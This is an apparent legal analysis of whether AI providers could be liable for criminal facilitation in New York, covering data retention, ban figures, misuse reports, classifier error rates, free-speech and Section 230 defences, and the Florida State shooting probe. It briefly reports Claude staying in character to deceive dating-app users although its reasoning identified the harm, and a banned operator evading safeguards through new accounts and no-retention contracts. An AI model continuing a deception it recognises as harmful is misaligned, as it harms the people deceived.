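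These records last for different periods. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require otherwise. Anthropic also deletes within 30 days, but according to its *How long do you store my data?*, if its software flags a chat as breaking the rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

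After two years, the only remaining record of a conversation may be its score. New York generally gives prosecutors two years to begin a misdemeanour case but five for a felony such as facilitating a murder. A felony charge in the fourth year could depend on the score of a conversation that no longer exists, and jurors could not judge what a reviewer would have concluded from reading it.

The companies publish some totals. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The two figures may not count the same kinds of bans, because the 2026 page lists breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries among the grounds for a ban, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy. A ban for connecting from an unsupported country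 is not evidence that the company believed the user was planning a crime.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. This ratio is the closest figure on the page to an error rate, but it is a poor substitute because appeals amounted to only about 3.5 per cent of bans, and a fraudster with hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban. Anthropic does not report there how often its misuse classifiers are wrong.

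Child abuse images are easier to detect reliably than criminal intent in a conversation. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the American centre for missing and exploited children in those six months, 12,614 came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period. A match is strong evidence because possessing the image is itself a crime. Conversations don't provide comparable evidence, since someone planning a poisoning and someone writing a novel can type the same sentence.

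### What the misuse reports reveal

The big providers also publish reports on people they have caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it knew most about. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and warns that they are not typical. These reports therefore make criminals look easier to recognise than they usually are.

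Some users more or less stated their purpose in the text they had the AI work on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case the platform noticed. Anthropic found a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to write briefings on getting European goods into Russia through a third country. The briefings openly described this as a way around trade controls. An employee of the AI provider who read them at the time would have had little doubt about their purpose.

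Other schemes could not be detected from any single conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

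Sometimes the information came from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that WhatsApp supplied the lead for an investigation of scammers in Cambodia. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Google's security firm, Mandiant, and on activity in Google's model, Gemini. An AI company that also investigates break-ins can learn about an attack from the victim and then look for the attacker among its users. It may still find only part of the plan, because OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders sometimes use different companies' models for different stages.

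The wording of these reports would interest a prosecutor because it records beliefs about probability, which New York's offence requires. OpenAI says the influence operators it describes were "likely" part of a private company's social media team. Anthropic has "medium confidence" that one surveillance operation was a government contractor's work and "high confidence" that two others had links to Iranian security agencies. However, such statements often concern who the user was, and they usually accompany the announcement of a ban.

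Anthropic is far more cautious about biology. It describes five groups of researchers whose work could have helped a weapons programme, but does not claim that any of them intended harm. A defence lawyer would certainly read the jury Anthropic's statement that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons.

### A million conversations, a hundred of them criminal

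Suppose a provider's users hold 1,000,000 conversations about poisons, and 100 of these involve criminal intent. The rest come from people such as students, worried parents and crime writers. The provider's classifier flags 95 per cent of the criminal conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That makes 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 10,094 flags are correct, even though the classifier sorts about 99 per cent of conversations correctly.

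Employees then read the flagged conversations, of which 95 are criminal and 9,999 are innocent. Suppose they recognise all 95 criminal ones but also mistake 2 per cent of the innocent ones, about 200, for criminal. Their review would raise the ratio of criminal to innocent conversations by a factor of 50, and about 32 per cent of the conversations they judged criminal would actually be criminal.

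Finally, the provider checks whether the user has opened other accounts under false names. If 60 per cent of criminal users and 6 per cent of innocent ones have done so, and these rates are the same whatever convinced the reviewers, finding such accounts raises the odds that the user is criminal by a further factor of 10. The probability is then about 83 per cent.

| Conversations remaining | Criminal | Innocent | Share that is criminal |
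|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Thought criminal by a reviewer | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| Also linked to false names | 57 | 12 | 83% |

If "probable" means more than 50 per cent likely, only the check for false names raises the probability of guilt that high. A reviewer who knew all these figures and reasoned perfectly would conclude, after reading an alarming conversation, that the user was probably innocent. A 32 per cent chance of a poisoning could easily be enough for liability under a recklessness standard, but it doesn't meet New York's standard.

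Once the classifier has flagged a conversation, further evidence must multiply the odds of guilt by about 105 to make guilt as likely as innocence. The order in which that evidence arrives does not affect the final probability. The false names raised the chance of guilt above 50 per cent only because the provider checked for them after the human review. Had it checked for them first, the chance would have risen only to about 9 per cent, and the human review would then have raised it above 50 per cent.

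The result also depends heavily on the number of criminal conversations assumed at the start. If 1,000 of the million conversations were criminal, the review alone would bring the chance to about 83 per cent. If only 10 were, all three steps together would bring it to just 32 per cent. A provider can't look this number up, because it learns about most criminal conversations through the same flags whose reliability it is trying to judge.

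### Several signs with one cause

The calculation assumed that false names were no more common among the 200 innocent users who had alarmed a reviewer than among innocent users in general. Few real warning signs are independent in this way. A novelist writing about a poisoner sets off the classifier by asking about fatal doses, and the same questions alarm the reviewer. She probably asked similar questions last week. The reviewer might count these as three separate warning signs, although they all come from her work on one book.

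Suppose the last sign were a history of similar questions instead of false names. It appears in 60 per cent of the criminal users and 6 per cent of innocent users generally, but in 30 per cent of the 200 innocent users still under consideration, because people who worry reviewers tend to ask about poison a lot. Using this sign would leave 57 criminal users and 60 innocent ones. The chance that a remaining user was criminal would be 49 per cent, but an expert who wrongly treated the sign as independent of the others would tell the jury it was 83 per cent.

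Information from outside the service is more likely to be independent. WhatsApp's lead about the Cambodian scammers did not depend on how OpenAI's software classifies a message, and a victim's complaint would not either. But AI companies share their suspicions with one another, so a provider could get its own suspicion back from a partner and mistake it for new evidence.

Related signs can also be stronger evidence together than separately. Anthropic notes that the Moscow manager's price requests, tender documents and supplier searches were all mundane individually. Their combination, read alongside the briefings, revealed what the purchases were for.

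### What an employee could have believed

The 83 per cent is what somebody could have concluded with all the evidence, the right figures and time to think, but the offence requires that somebody actually concluded it. The figure might first appear in an expert's report three years after the event, and the only person who had seen the conversation might have skimmed it at the end of a shift and formed no view.

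The difference between a reviewer's belief and the real probability can also hurt a provider. People often forget how rare the thing they are looking for is, so a reviewer might feel 90 per cent sure that a user is a criminal when the real chance is 32 per cent. If that user did intend a poisoning, and further answers from the model helped with it, the reviewer's overconfident belief would still count against the provider.

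Some internal documents would be much better evidence than the calculation:

- A reviewer's note is most useful if the form separates breaking the rules from planning a crime. OpenAI says its reviewers consider whether a user may carry out an act of violence as well as whether the activity violates its policies. An answer to the first question is far closer to the statute than a ban is.
- Messages between colleagues can show how worried they were about a particular user. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about failures to report violence.
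- Internal tests of a classifier show what its flags meant to the staff. A manager who has read that reviewers confirm 70 per cent of the highest scores will take such a score more seriously than one who has read that they confirm 1 per cent.
- The file on a successful appeal may explain why the company let a banned user return. If an employee wrote that the user was probably dangerous but paid well, a prosecutor would have something close to the Direct Sales correspondence.

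An access log can then connect such documents to a person and a time. Anthropic requires some businesses to let it keep their conversations with its strongest models for 30 days. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, reviewers cannot suppress or alter the record that is made when they open one of these conversations. That would make it difficult for an employee who had read a conversation to deny it, or for a prosecutor to falsely claim that an employee had.

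### The belief must come before the help

Suppose a model explains on Monday how to disable a lock, an employee reads the conversation on Tuesday, and the user commits a burglary on Wednesday. If the model gave no further help after the employee read the conversation, any belief the employee formed about the user's intent came too late to establish facilitation. A prosecutor therefore needs to compare when the model gave useful answers with when employees read or discussed the conversation. The time of the flag is not enough, because the conversation may have waited in a queue for days before anyone read it.

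Agents complicate the timing. If the user gave an agent a long task on Monday and it was still working on Tuesday afternoon, everything it did after the employee read the conversation counts as help given with the required belief. Whether the employee could have stopped the agent would then matter a good deal.

Published misuse reports rarely contain both sets of times. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but its report does not give the date an employee first read any of the conversations. That date could decide a facilitation charge brought on the same facts.

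In another of Anthropic's cases, from May 2026, its classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research into making chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude then helped edit the chikungunya research and wrote much of the code that diverted sensitive requests to other companies' models.

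So Anthropic suspected the operator before its model gave some of this help. But the operator had returned under new identities, so the suspicion would count only if an employee had realised, while the help continued, who was behind the new accounts. A more basic problem is that research on a virus may be lawful.

### Reading a conversation after the crime

In the worked example, about 295 conversations alarmed a reviewer. If one of those users poisons somebody, jurors will read that conversation knowing about the death, and its lines about doses will look like a confession. Judges should let the defence produce the 200 innocent conversations that looked equally bad, because jurors won't see them otherwise. Experienced reviewers who don't know the outcomes could also sort a batch that mixes the poisoner's conversation with innocent ones. If they can't pick out the poisoner, the company's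 reviewer is less likely to have done so.

Investigators also write misuse reports with hindsight. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares what one user told ChatGPT about his tactics with activity that investigators later found online. The June report relies partly on posts that appeared on X after ChatGPT wrote the text. A prosecutor who quoted such a report to prove what OpenAI believed while it was still serving these accounts would be attributing to the company a conclusion that no one yet had the evidence to reach.

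OpenAI has said it would report the first Tumbler Ridge account under its new rules, but this does not establish what any reviewer believed in June 2025.

### Getting the records and using them in court

OpenAI's policy for 2026 says it discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI (2025)). Investigators can usually obtain account details with a subpoena, but they normally need a search warrant for conversations. If they fear that a user will delete data first, federal law lets them ask the company to preserve it for 90 days. Anthropic notes that such a request does not itself require the company to disclose anything. Court orders can also disrupt deletion schedules. During The New York Times's lawsuit, OpenAI told users that a court order had affected what data it kept.

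Government requests to OpenAI for user data are few but growing quickly. Between July and December 2025 OpenAI received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. In the next six months it received 146 content requests. Between the two periods, requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28.

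A warrant for one user's conversations may not produce the company reviewers' notes about that user. Prosecutors have to investigate the company to get those, as Florida has done by subpoenaing OpenAI. A corporation can't withhold documents because they incriminate it, since the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects only people. But it can generally withhold confidential requests for legal advice, which could hide some of the frankest discussion if employees routinely ask lawyers whether to report a user to the police.

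A prosecutor should be able to get a chat log before the jury fairly easily. New York courts accept routine business records, and the prosecutor would offer the user's messages to show what the user had told the company, whether or not the messages were true. Proving who wrote them is harder. Hackers whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An employee watching that traffic might have blamed the key's innocent owner. That belief could still satisfy the statute, because the employee would have been right about the intent of the person using the key and wrong only about their identity.

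Usage records are harder to interpret when the account belongs to a reseller. One account in Anthropic's biology cases passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. A reviewer's suspicion of one customer would not amount to a belief about the others, even though the records list them all under the same account.

The log can also supply the corroboration that section 115.15 requires when an offender testifies against a facilitator. If the provider has deleted the log, the prosecutor might find a copy on the offender's phone.

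The rule that an offender's testimony needs corroboration will seldom protect an AI company, because an offender rarely knows what the company's employees thought. The employee who reviewed the user's account does know, and may also be guilty of facilitation if they helped to keep the account open. New York also has a general rule that a jury cannot convict on an accomplice's unsupported testimony, so the testimony of a reviewer who cooperates against the company in return for leniency would probably need corroboration. The access log and the reviewer's notes from the time could provide it.

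### When the provider has no conversations

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no record of conversations, flags or bans for people who run the model on their own machines. Police who search an offender's computer may still find what the model supplied. Evidence of the developer's belief would have to come from what it knew before publication and anything a downloader told it. An email asking for help to make the model imitate a named bank's login page would be much stronger evidence than a large number of anonymous downloads. If another company hosts the model as an online service, that company has the usage data, and its staff are the people who could form a belief from it.

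A provider can also have good records of how a user built something but none of how it was later used. Anthropic describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on the service's own premises with local models. Banning the consultant ended Claude's part in the design work but had no effect on the system. OpenAI says that China's online influence strategy emphasises open-weight models run locally. People who want to hide their activity can therefore choose tools that leave providers with little evidence of it.

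Businesses can get much the same privacy by contract. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or answers after processing a request. When software flags content, staff learn only the type of risk and its apparent severity. They can't see the content itself unless it is an image that may show child abuse. A flag might lead an employee to suspect a customer, but in the worked example the chance of criminal intent was below 1 per cent after a flag that nobody could follow up.

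OpenAI is also testing software that looks for patterns across several conversations while the content stays on the customer's systems or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, announces a similar service. That service sends flags straight to the customer without requiring an Anthropic employee to review them. Anthropic had previously insisted on keeping conversations with its strongest models for 30 days because some misuse can be seen only across many requests.

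Offering such terms to every eligible business is unlikely to count as wilful blindness, but moving one customer onto them because that customer's conversations had become alarming could.

Under contracts like these, the customer holds any records that still exist. If a bank's employee uses a model to steal from depositors, the alert goes to the bank's security team, and prosecutors can seek the conversation from the bank. This works badly if the customer is the offender. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a no-retention service to hide what its researchers were asking, and after the bans the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with the same kind of contract. An operator like that would mainly use an alert to learn what to disguise next time.

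## Free speech and platform immunity as limits

A prosecutor might be able to prove that a manager at an American AI provider read a user's conversation, thought the user was probably planning a burglary and let the model keep helping, and that the user relied on its advice to break in. The provider would still have two defences unrelated to the elements of facilitation. One is the First Amendment's protection of free speech, since a chatbot mostly supplies words. The other is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment limits both state and federal charges, while Section 230 limits only state ones.

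### Advice for a burglar and books for everyone

The judges in *People v. Gordon* left open whether words alone can be facilitation, and the U.S. Supreme Court has never set out a general rule for speech that gives practical help with crime. Its best-known test, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), protects people who urge others to break the law unless they intend to cause a crime right away and are likely to succeed. That test suits a speech to an angry crowd but is a poor fit for instructions, because a burglar can use a guide to disabling an alarm long after it is written.

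The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 article, found that lower courts had reached no consistent result. He proposed that the government should be able to punish speech that substantially helps crime in three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people who he knows are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords, even if the speaker publishes it to everyone.
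- The speech helps with extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

Volokh was confident only about the first. He imagined a retired burglar whose friend asks how to open a particular safe. The burglar says he would rather his friend gave up crime, and he wants no share of the money, but he explains anyway. Volokh thought this advice deserved no more protection than advice from someone who wanted the burglary to happen, because in both cases its only likely use is to commit the crime. The retired burglar is very close to the indifferent helper that New York wrote its facilitation offence to cover.

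The publisher of a chemistry textbook can be fairly sure that some reader will misuse the chapter on explosives, especially once the police have found a copy in a bomb-maker's flat. But she cannot keep the book from that reader without also keeping it from students. Volokh compared her to a brewer who supplies a college town knowing that some of the beer will reach minors. That is lawful, although selling beer to a customer known to be a minor is not.

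Volokh's reasoning depends on whether the speaker knows something about the listener and could refuse him without refusing everyone, so a chatbot's answer does not count as private advice merely because it goes to one person. A provider that knows only that some of its users are burglars resembles the publisher, while the manager who read the conversation resembles the retired burglar. Judges often prefer a narrow reading of a statute to one that might be unconstitutional, so the First Amendment gives New York judges another reason to read "a person who intends to commit a crime" as a particular person.

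Volokh's third situation could apply to a developer that publishes the weights of a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon. In his view, the Constitution might allow a legislature to punish the developer even if it had no particular user in mind. New York's facilitation statute requires a belief about the person being helped, so the state would need a different law to punish such a developer.

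### How sure the speaker must be

In 1993 a contract killer named James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. He had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin Press and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, and in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit.

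Paladin had made the case unusually easy by conceding, for the purposes of its motion to dismiss, that it intended to help criminals. No AI company is likely to concede that. The judges also suggested that the Constitution might sometimes protect a publisher who knows that readers could misuse its information but does not intend them to. Volokh doubted that a ban limited to intentional help would do much good. After the lawsuit took *Hit Man* off the market, people who only wanted to fight censorship posted copies online, and such a ban would not cover them. Suppressing the copies would require a much broader ban and, he feared, far more intrusive control of the internet.

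In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that makes it a crime to "encourage or induce" noncitizens to live in the country illegally. Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising that adult adoption would make them citizens. Read literally, the law might also cover a grandmother who tells her noncitizen grandson she hopes he will stay illegally. Seven justices read it to cover only purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific unlawful acts.

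Justice Barrett's opinion in *Hansen* used "facilitation" as another name for aiding and abetting, which, unlike New York's facilitation offence, requires an intention that the crime happen. *Hansen* therefore establishes that the government may punish purposeful help given in words, but it leaves open whether purpose is always necessary. A provider would argue that the law was upheld because it required purpose.

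*Counterman v. Colorado* is better for prosecutors. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of frightening messages to a singer he had never met, and a Colorado court convicted him without proof that he realised how threatening they were. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning he was aware that people might take his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway. New York's standard would comfortably pass that test, because someone who believes a crime is probable is aware of more than a risk.

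But *Counterman* is about threats, which have little value. Justice Kagan noted that incitement requires intent, partly because it is so close to ordinary political speech. A provider would argue that an explanation of how alarms work is useful to homeowners, so the same intent requirement should protect it. This argument is good if the provider published the explanation, but much weaker if it gave the explanation only to a man its manager thought was about to break into a warehouse.

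Congress drew much the same line in its ban on teaching bomb-making. One part covers anyone who teaches or publishes the information intending it to be used for a federal crime of violence. The other covers giving it to a person "knowing that such person intends" to use it that way. Volokh's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* describes this second part as basically dealing with information given to individuals. The second part is the closest federal counterpart to New York's offence, but it requires knowledge of the recipient's intent.

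An older federal law makes it a crime to teach people to make explosives while "having reason to know" that somebody will use them in a riot. As written, this standard is lower than New York's. A federal appeals court upheld a conviction under the law in 1972, but Volokh counted the decision among those about knowing help, so it is weak support for punishing help given without knowledge.

When only an identified user receives the answer, the First Amendment probably allows liability if the provider believed that user would probably commit a crime, though no Supreme Court decision confirms this. Volokh's first situation requires only that the listener be "likely" to use the information for a crime, and he named criminal facilitation as one of the traditional offences it covers. New York's statute is also easier to defend because it requires that somebody commit a felony, so a provider that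 wrongly suspected a novelist and answered her anyway has committed no crime. A law without that requirement would punish some speech that never helped anybody break the law.

### Words as part of the crime

Prosecutors would probably also rely on the exception for speech "integral to criminal conduct". It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company to force it into an illegal restraint of trade. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005 but has since revived it and used the exception to justify bans on child pornography and on soliciting crime.

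A burglary plan that a model draws up from the user's photographs is arguably as much a part of the burglary as the crowbar. This argument can become circular, because a legislature could make any speech a crime and then call the speech integral to that crime. Facilitation laws partly avoid this problem because the burglary is a crime regardless of the speech.

In an essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the law professor Ronald Krotoszynski argues that free speech limits on prosecution should apply to every crime committed by speaking. Prosecutors should not be able to avoid those limits by charging solicitation instead of incitement, and the same would apply to facilitation. That seems right, but it would not protect the manager who helped a suspected burglar, because Krotoszynski would let courts consider whether the speech caused or threatened serious harm.

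Some of what AI systems do is hardly speech. When an agent transfers money out of a stolen account, the bank's computer carries out an instruction and nobody learns anything from it. Code is harder to classify because people can read it as well as run it. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that, even if software has some constitutional protection, the government could punish people for distributing a program they knew would probably be used for illegal bookmaking. A prosecutor would cite that decision if a model had written a program for a hacker.

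### Whether a model's output is speech

Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output has come up mostly in civil suits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", Cheddar reported. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Two months later she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026). The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

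FIRE, a free speech group, told the courts that judges have a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that model output is speech, and that the alternative is to let the government decide what answers models may give. This worry is reasonable, because if output had no protection at all, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor.

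The main counterargument is that nobody is speaking when a language model produces text. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who described language models as systems that stitch words together according to probability, without intending to communicate. Even if that is right, the user still has an interest in the output. A student who asks how poisons work wants the information and can learn from it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

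Judges in 2026 have mostly avoided deciding whether free speech limits the liability of AI providers. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images, after a challenge by xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. He relied on the lack of irreparable harm and the balance of harms, and according to Gizmodo, he promised to fully consider the "complex" constitutional issues later. In a social media case in August, a judge in San Jose held that blocking content is protected speech but recommending it is not. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks this distinction. If other judges applied the distinction to chatbots, a refusal to answer might have more protection than an answer.

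The suit over the Florida State University shooting may produce a clearer ruling. OpenAI asked a federal court in September to dismiss it, and a victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Whether a model's output is speech matters less for facilitation than the lawyers' effort suggests. If it is speech, a manager who knowingly lets a model advise a likely burglar still falls within Volokh's first situation. If it is not, users' right to receive information still limits how far a state can go in making models useless to everyone else. The question would matter most if a prosecutor relied on a company's belief about its users in general.

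### What Section 230 covers

If someone posts a fraudulent advertisement on a message board, Section 230 lets the victims sue that person but usually not the board. Three things must be true for the protection to apply:

- The defendant provides or uses an online service.
- The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information.
- Somebody else provided that information.

Section 230 expressly exempts federal criminal law, so it would be no defence if Congress copied New York's facilitation offence. But it bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it, and courts have applied this to criminal charges as well as civil suits. In 2016 a California judge dismissed state pimping charges against the men who ran Backpage, largely because other people had written the advertisements. Congress later made an exception for some state sex trafficking and prostitution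 charges, but not for facilitation in general. A prosecution under New York's Article 115 would therefore have to overcome Section 230.

### Who wrote the answer

The prosecutor would reply that the model wrote the content. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information (quoted in Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, has said that a company loses the immunity if it contributed to creating the content, according to Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

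Two decisions by Judge Richard Seeborg on 24 March 2026 show that a platform's liability may depend on whether its AI helped create harmful content or only distributed it. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes both. Investors had lost money to scammers who advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg held that this material was "still the creation of Meta", although the scammers had inspired it, and that Section 230 did not protect the company at that stage. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, other plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's software had shown the scammers' advertisements to more people. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and dismissed the case.

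A chatbot provider is much closer to *Bouck*. If a user asks for a letter that will frighten pensioners into sending money and the model writes all of it, the provider would have a weaker claim to immunity than if the service had merely stored a letter the user had pasted in. Translating or polishing the user's letter would fall somewhere in between.

Seeborg's decision is fairly weak authority, however. In June he dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law barred the claims. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter also note that no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let such a claim proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tool made it a creator of the advertisement. But the decision fits a trend. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity early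 in a case when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed to unlawful content. And Character.AI has not pleaded Section 230 as a defense for what its chatbots say, as Fortune (2025) noted.

*Bouck* also touched on what a company knows. Meta argued that only software had reviewed the advertisements. Judge Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not rely on it to claim ignorance. Goldman criticizes the judge for skipping the hard question of when a machine knows something. The problem remains for facilitation in New York, because section 20.20 still requires a person who held the belief.

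The law firm Crowell makes the case for immunity by comparing AI platforms to the neutral services that courts have protected before, which pass along what users put in. This comparison works for a search tool that quotes web pages, but much less well for a model that composes a plan. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think that whether immunity applies depends on such design details, and they oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for AI.

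One possible compromise is an immunity designed for AI, which the law professor Jess Miers expects Congress will eventually need to create. She told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them. By contrast, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether.

Even a provider entitled to the immunity may not get it early in a case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued. Techdirt argues that this removes the law's main benefit, ending weak cases early. The decision does not bind New York's courts, but a judge there could follow its reasoning and let a prosecution continue while the parties argue about who wrote the answer.

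### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can also override state law directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In a March 2026 framework that Rinkerman quotes, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws and prevent a "fragmented patchwork" of rules.

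The framework is only a recommendation, and an executive order cannot repeal a state's criminal law. State cases continue, and in September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

If Congress passed a law overriding state AI rules, its effect on state facilitation laws would depend on the wording. New York's Article 115 also applies to gun dealers and people who lend cars, so it would be hard to call it an AI law. A new state offence written for AI providers would be much more likely to be overridden.

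### Fair warning from a 1965 statute

The Constitution also requires that people be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. A provider would argue that nobody reading a 1965 statute about helping criminals could have foreseen that it would cover a company whose software answers millions of people.

The classic case for this argument is *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, and prosecutors charged him under a law against moving stolen motor vehicles between states. Justice Holmes reversed the conviction because the word "vehicle" made people think of things that run on land, and a criminal law should give fair warning in language ordinary people understand.

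"Means or opportunity" is much broader than "vehicle". It does not describe any kind of device, and the drafters applied it to a telephone company in their commentary. New York's Penal Law also requires judges to read it according to the fair meaning of its words instead of strictly in the defendant's favour. Courts do not need an earlier case with the same facts to allow a conviction.

The word "probable" is likely clear enough too. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that required judges to estimate the risk posed by an imaginary typical version of a crime. The Court added that laws under which juries judge the risk posed by a defendant's actual conduct are generally acceptable. Facilitation laws are even easier to defend because the helper must actually have believed that a crime was probable, as when a manager writes that a customer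 will probably commit a robbery but keeps the account open, and that belief gives the helper considerable warning.

The objection is stronger if a prosecutor relies on the company's belief that some of its many users must be criminals, because the company could not have learned from sixty years of New York decisions about individual helpers that such a belief could make it liable.

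## Testing the elements on real cases against AI providers

No court appears to have tried an AI provider for criminal facilitation. Florida is investigating OpenAI under its ordinary complicity law over a mass shooting, and a Shanghai court has convicted two app developers of producing and disseminating obscene material. German prosecutors and scholars have worked out how their country's law on aiding crime would treat the people behind image models. None of these involves New York's facilitation offence, but their facts can show which of its elements would be hard to prove.

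### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with two murders and several attempted murders and intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026). Investigators say he used a gun that had been his stepmother's service weapon as a sheriff's deputy. His trial has been postponed again, to June 2027 (Chaney, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, 2026).

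After prosecutors reviewed the logs of Ikner's ChatGPT use, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The announcement does not include any messages from the logs.

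OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given "factual responses to questions" with information widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal. The widow of one shooting victim says it helped the gunman plan the attack, Law360 reports. Both accounts could be accurate, because factual, public information can help someone plan a shooting.

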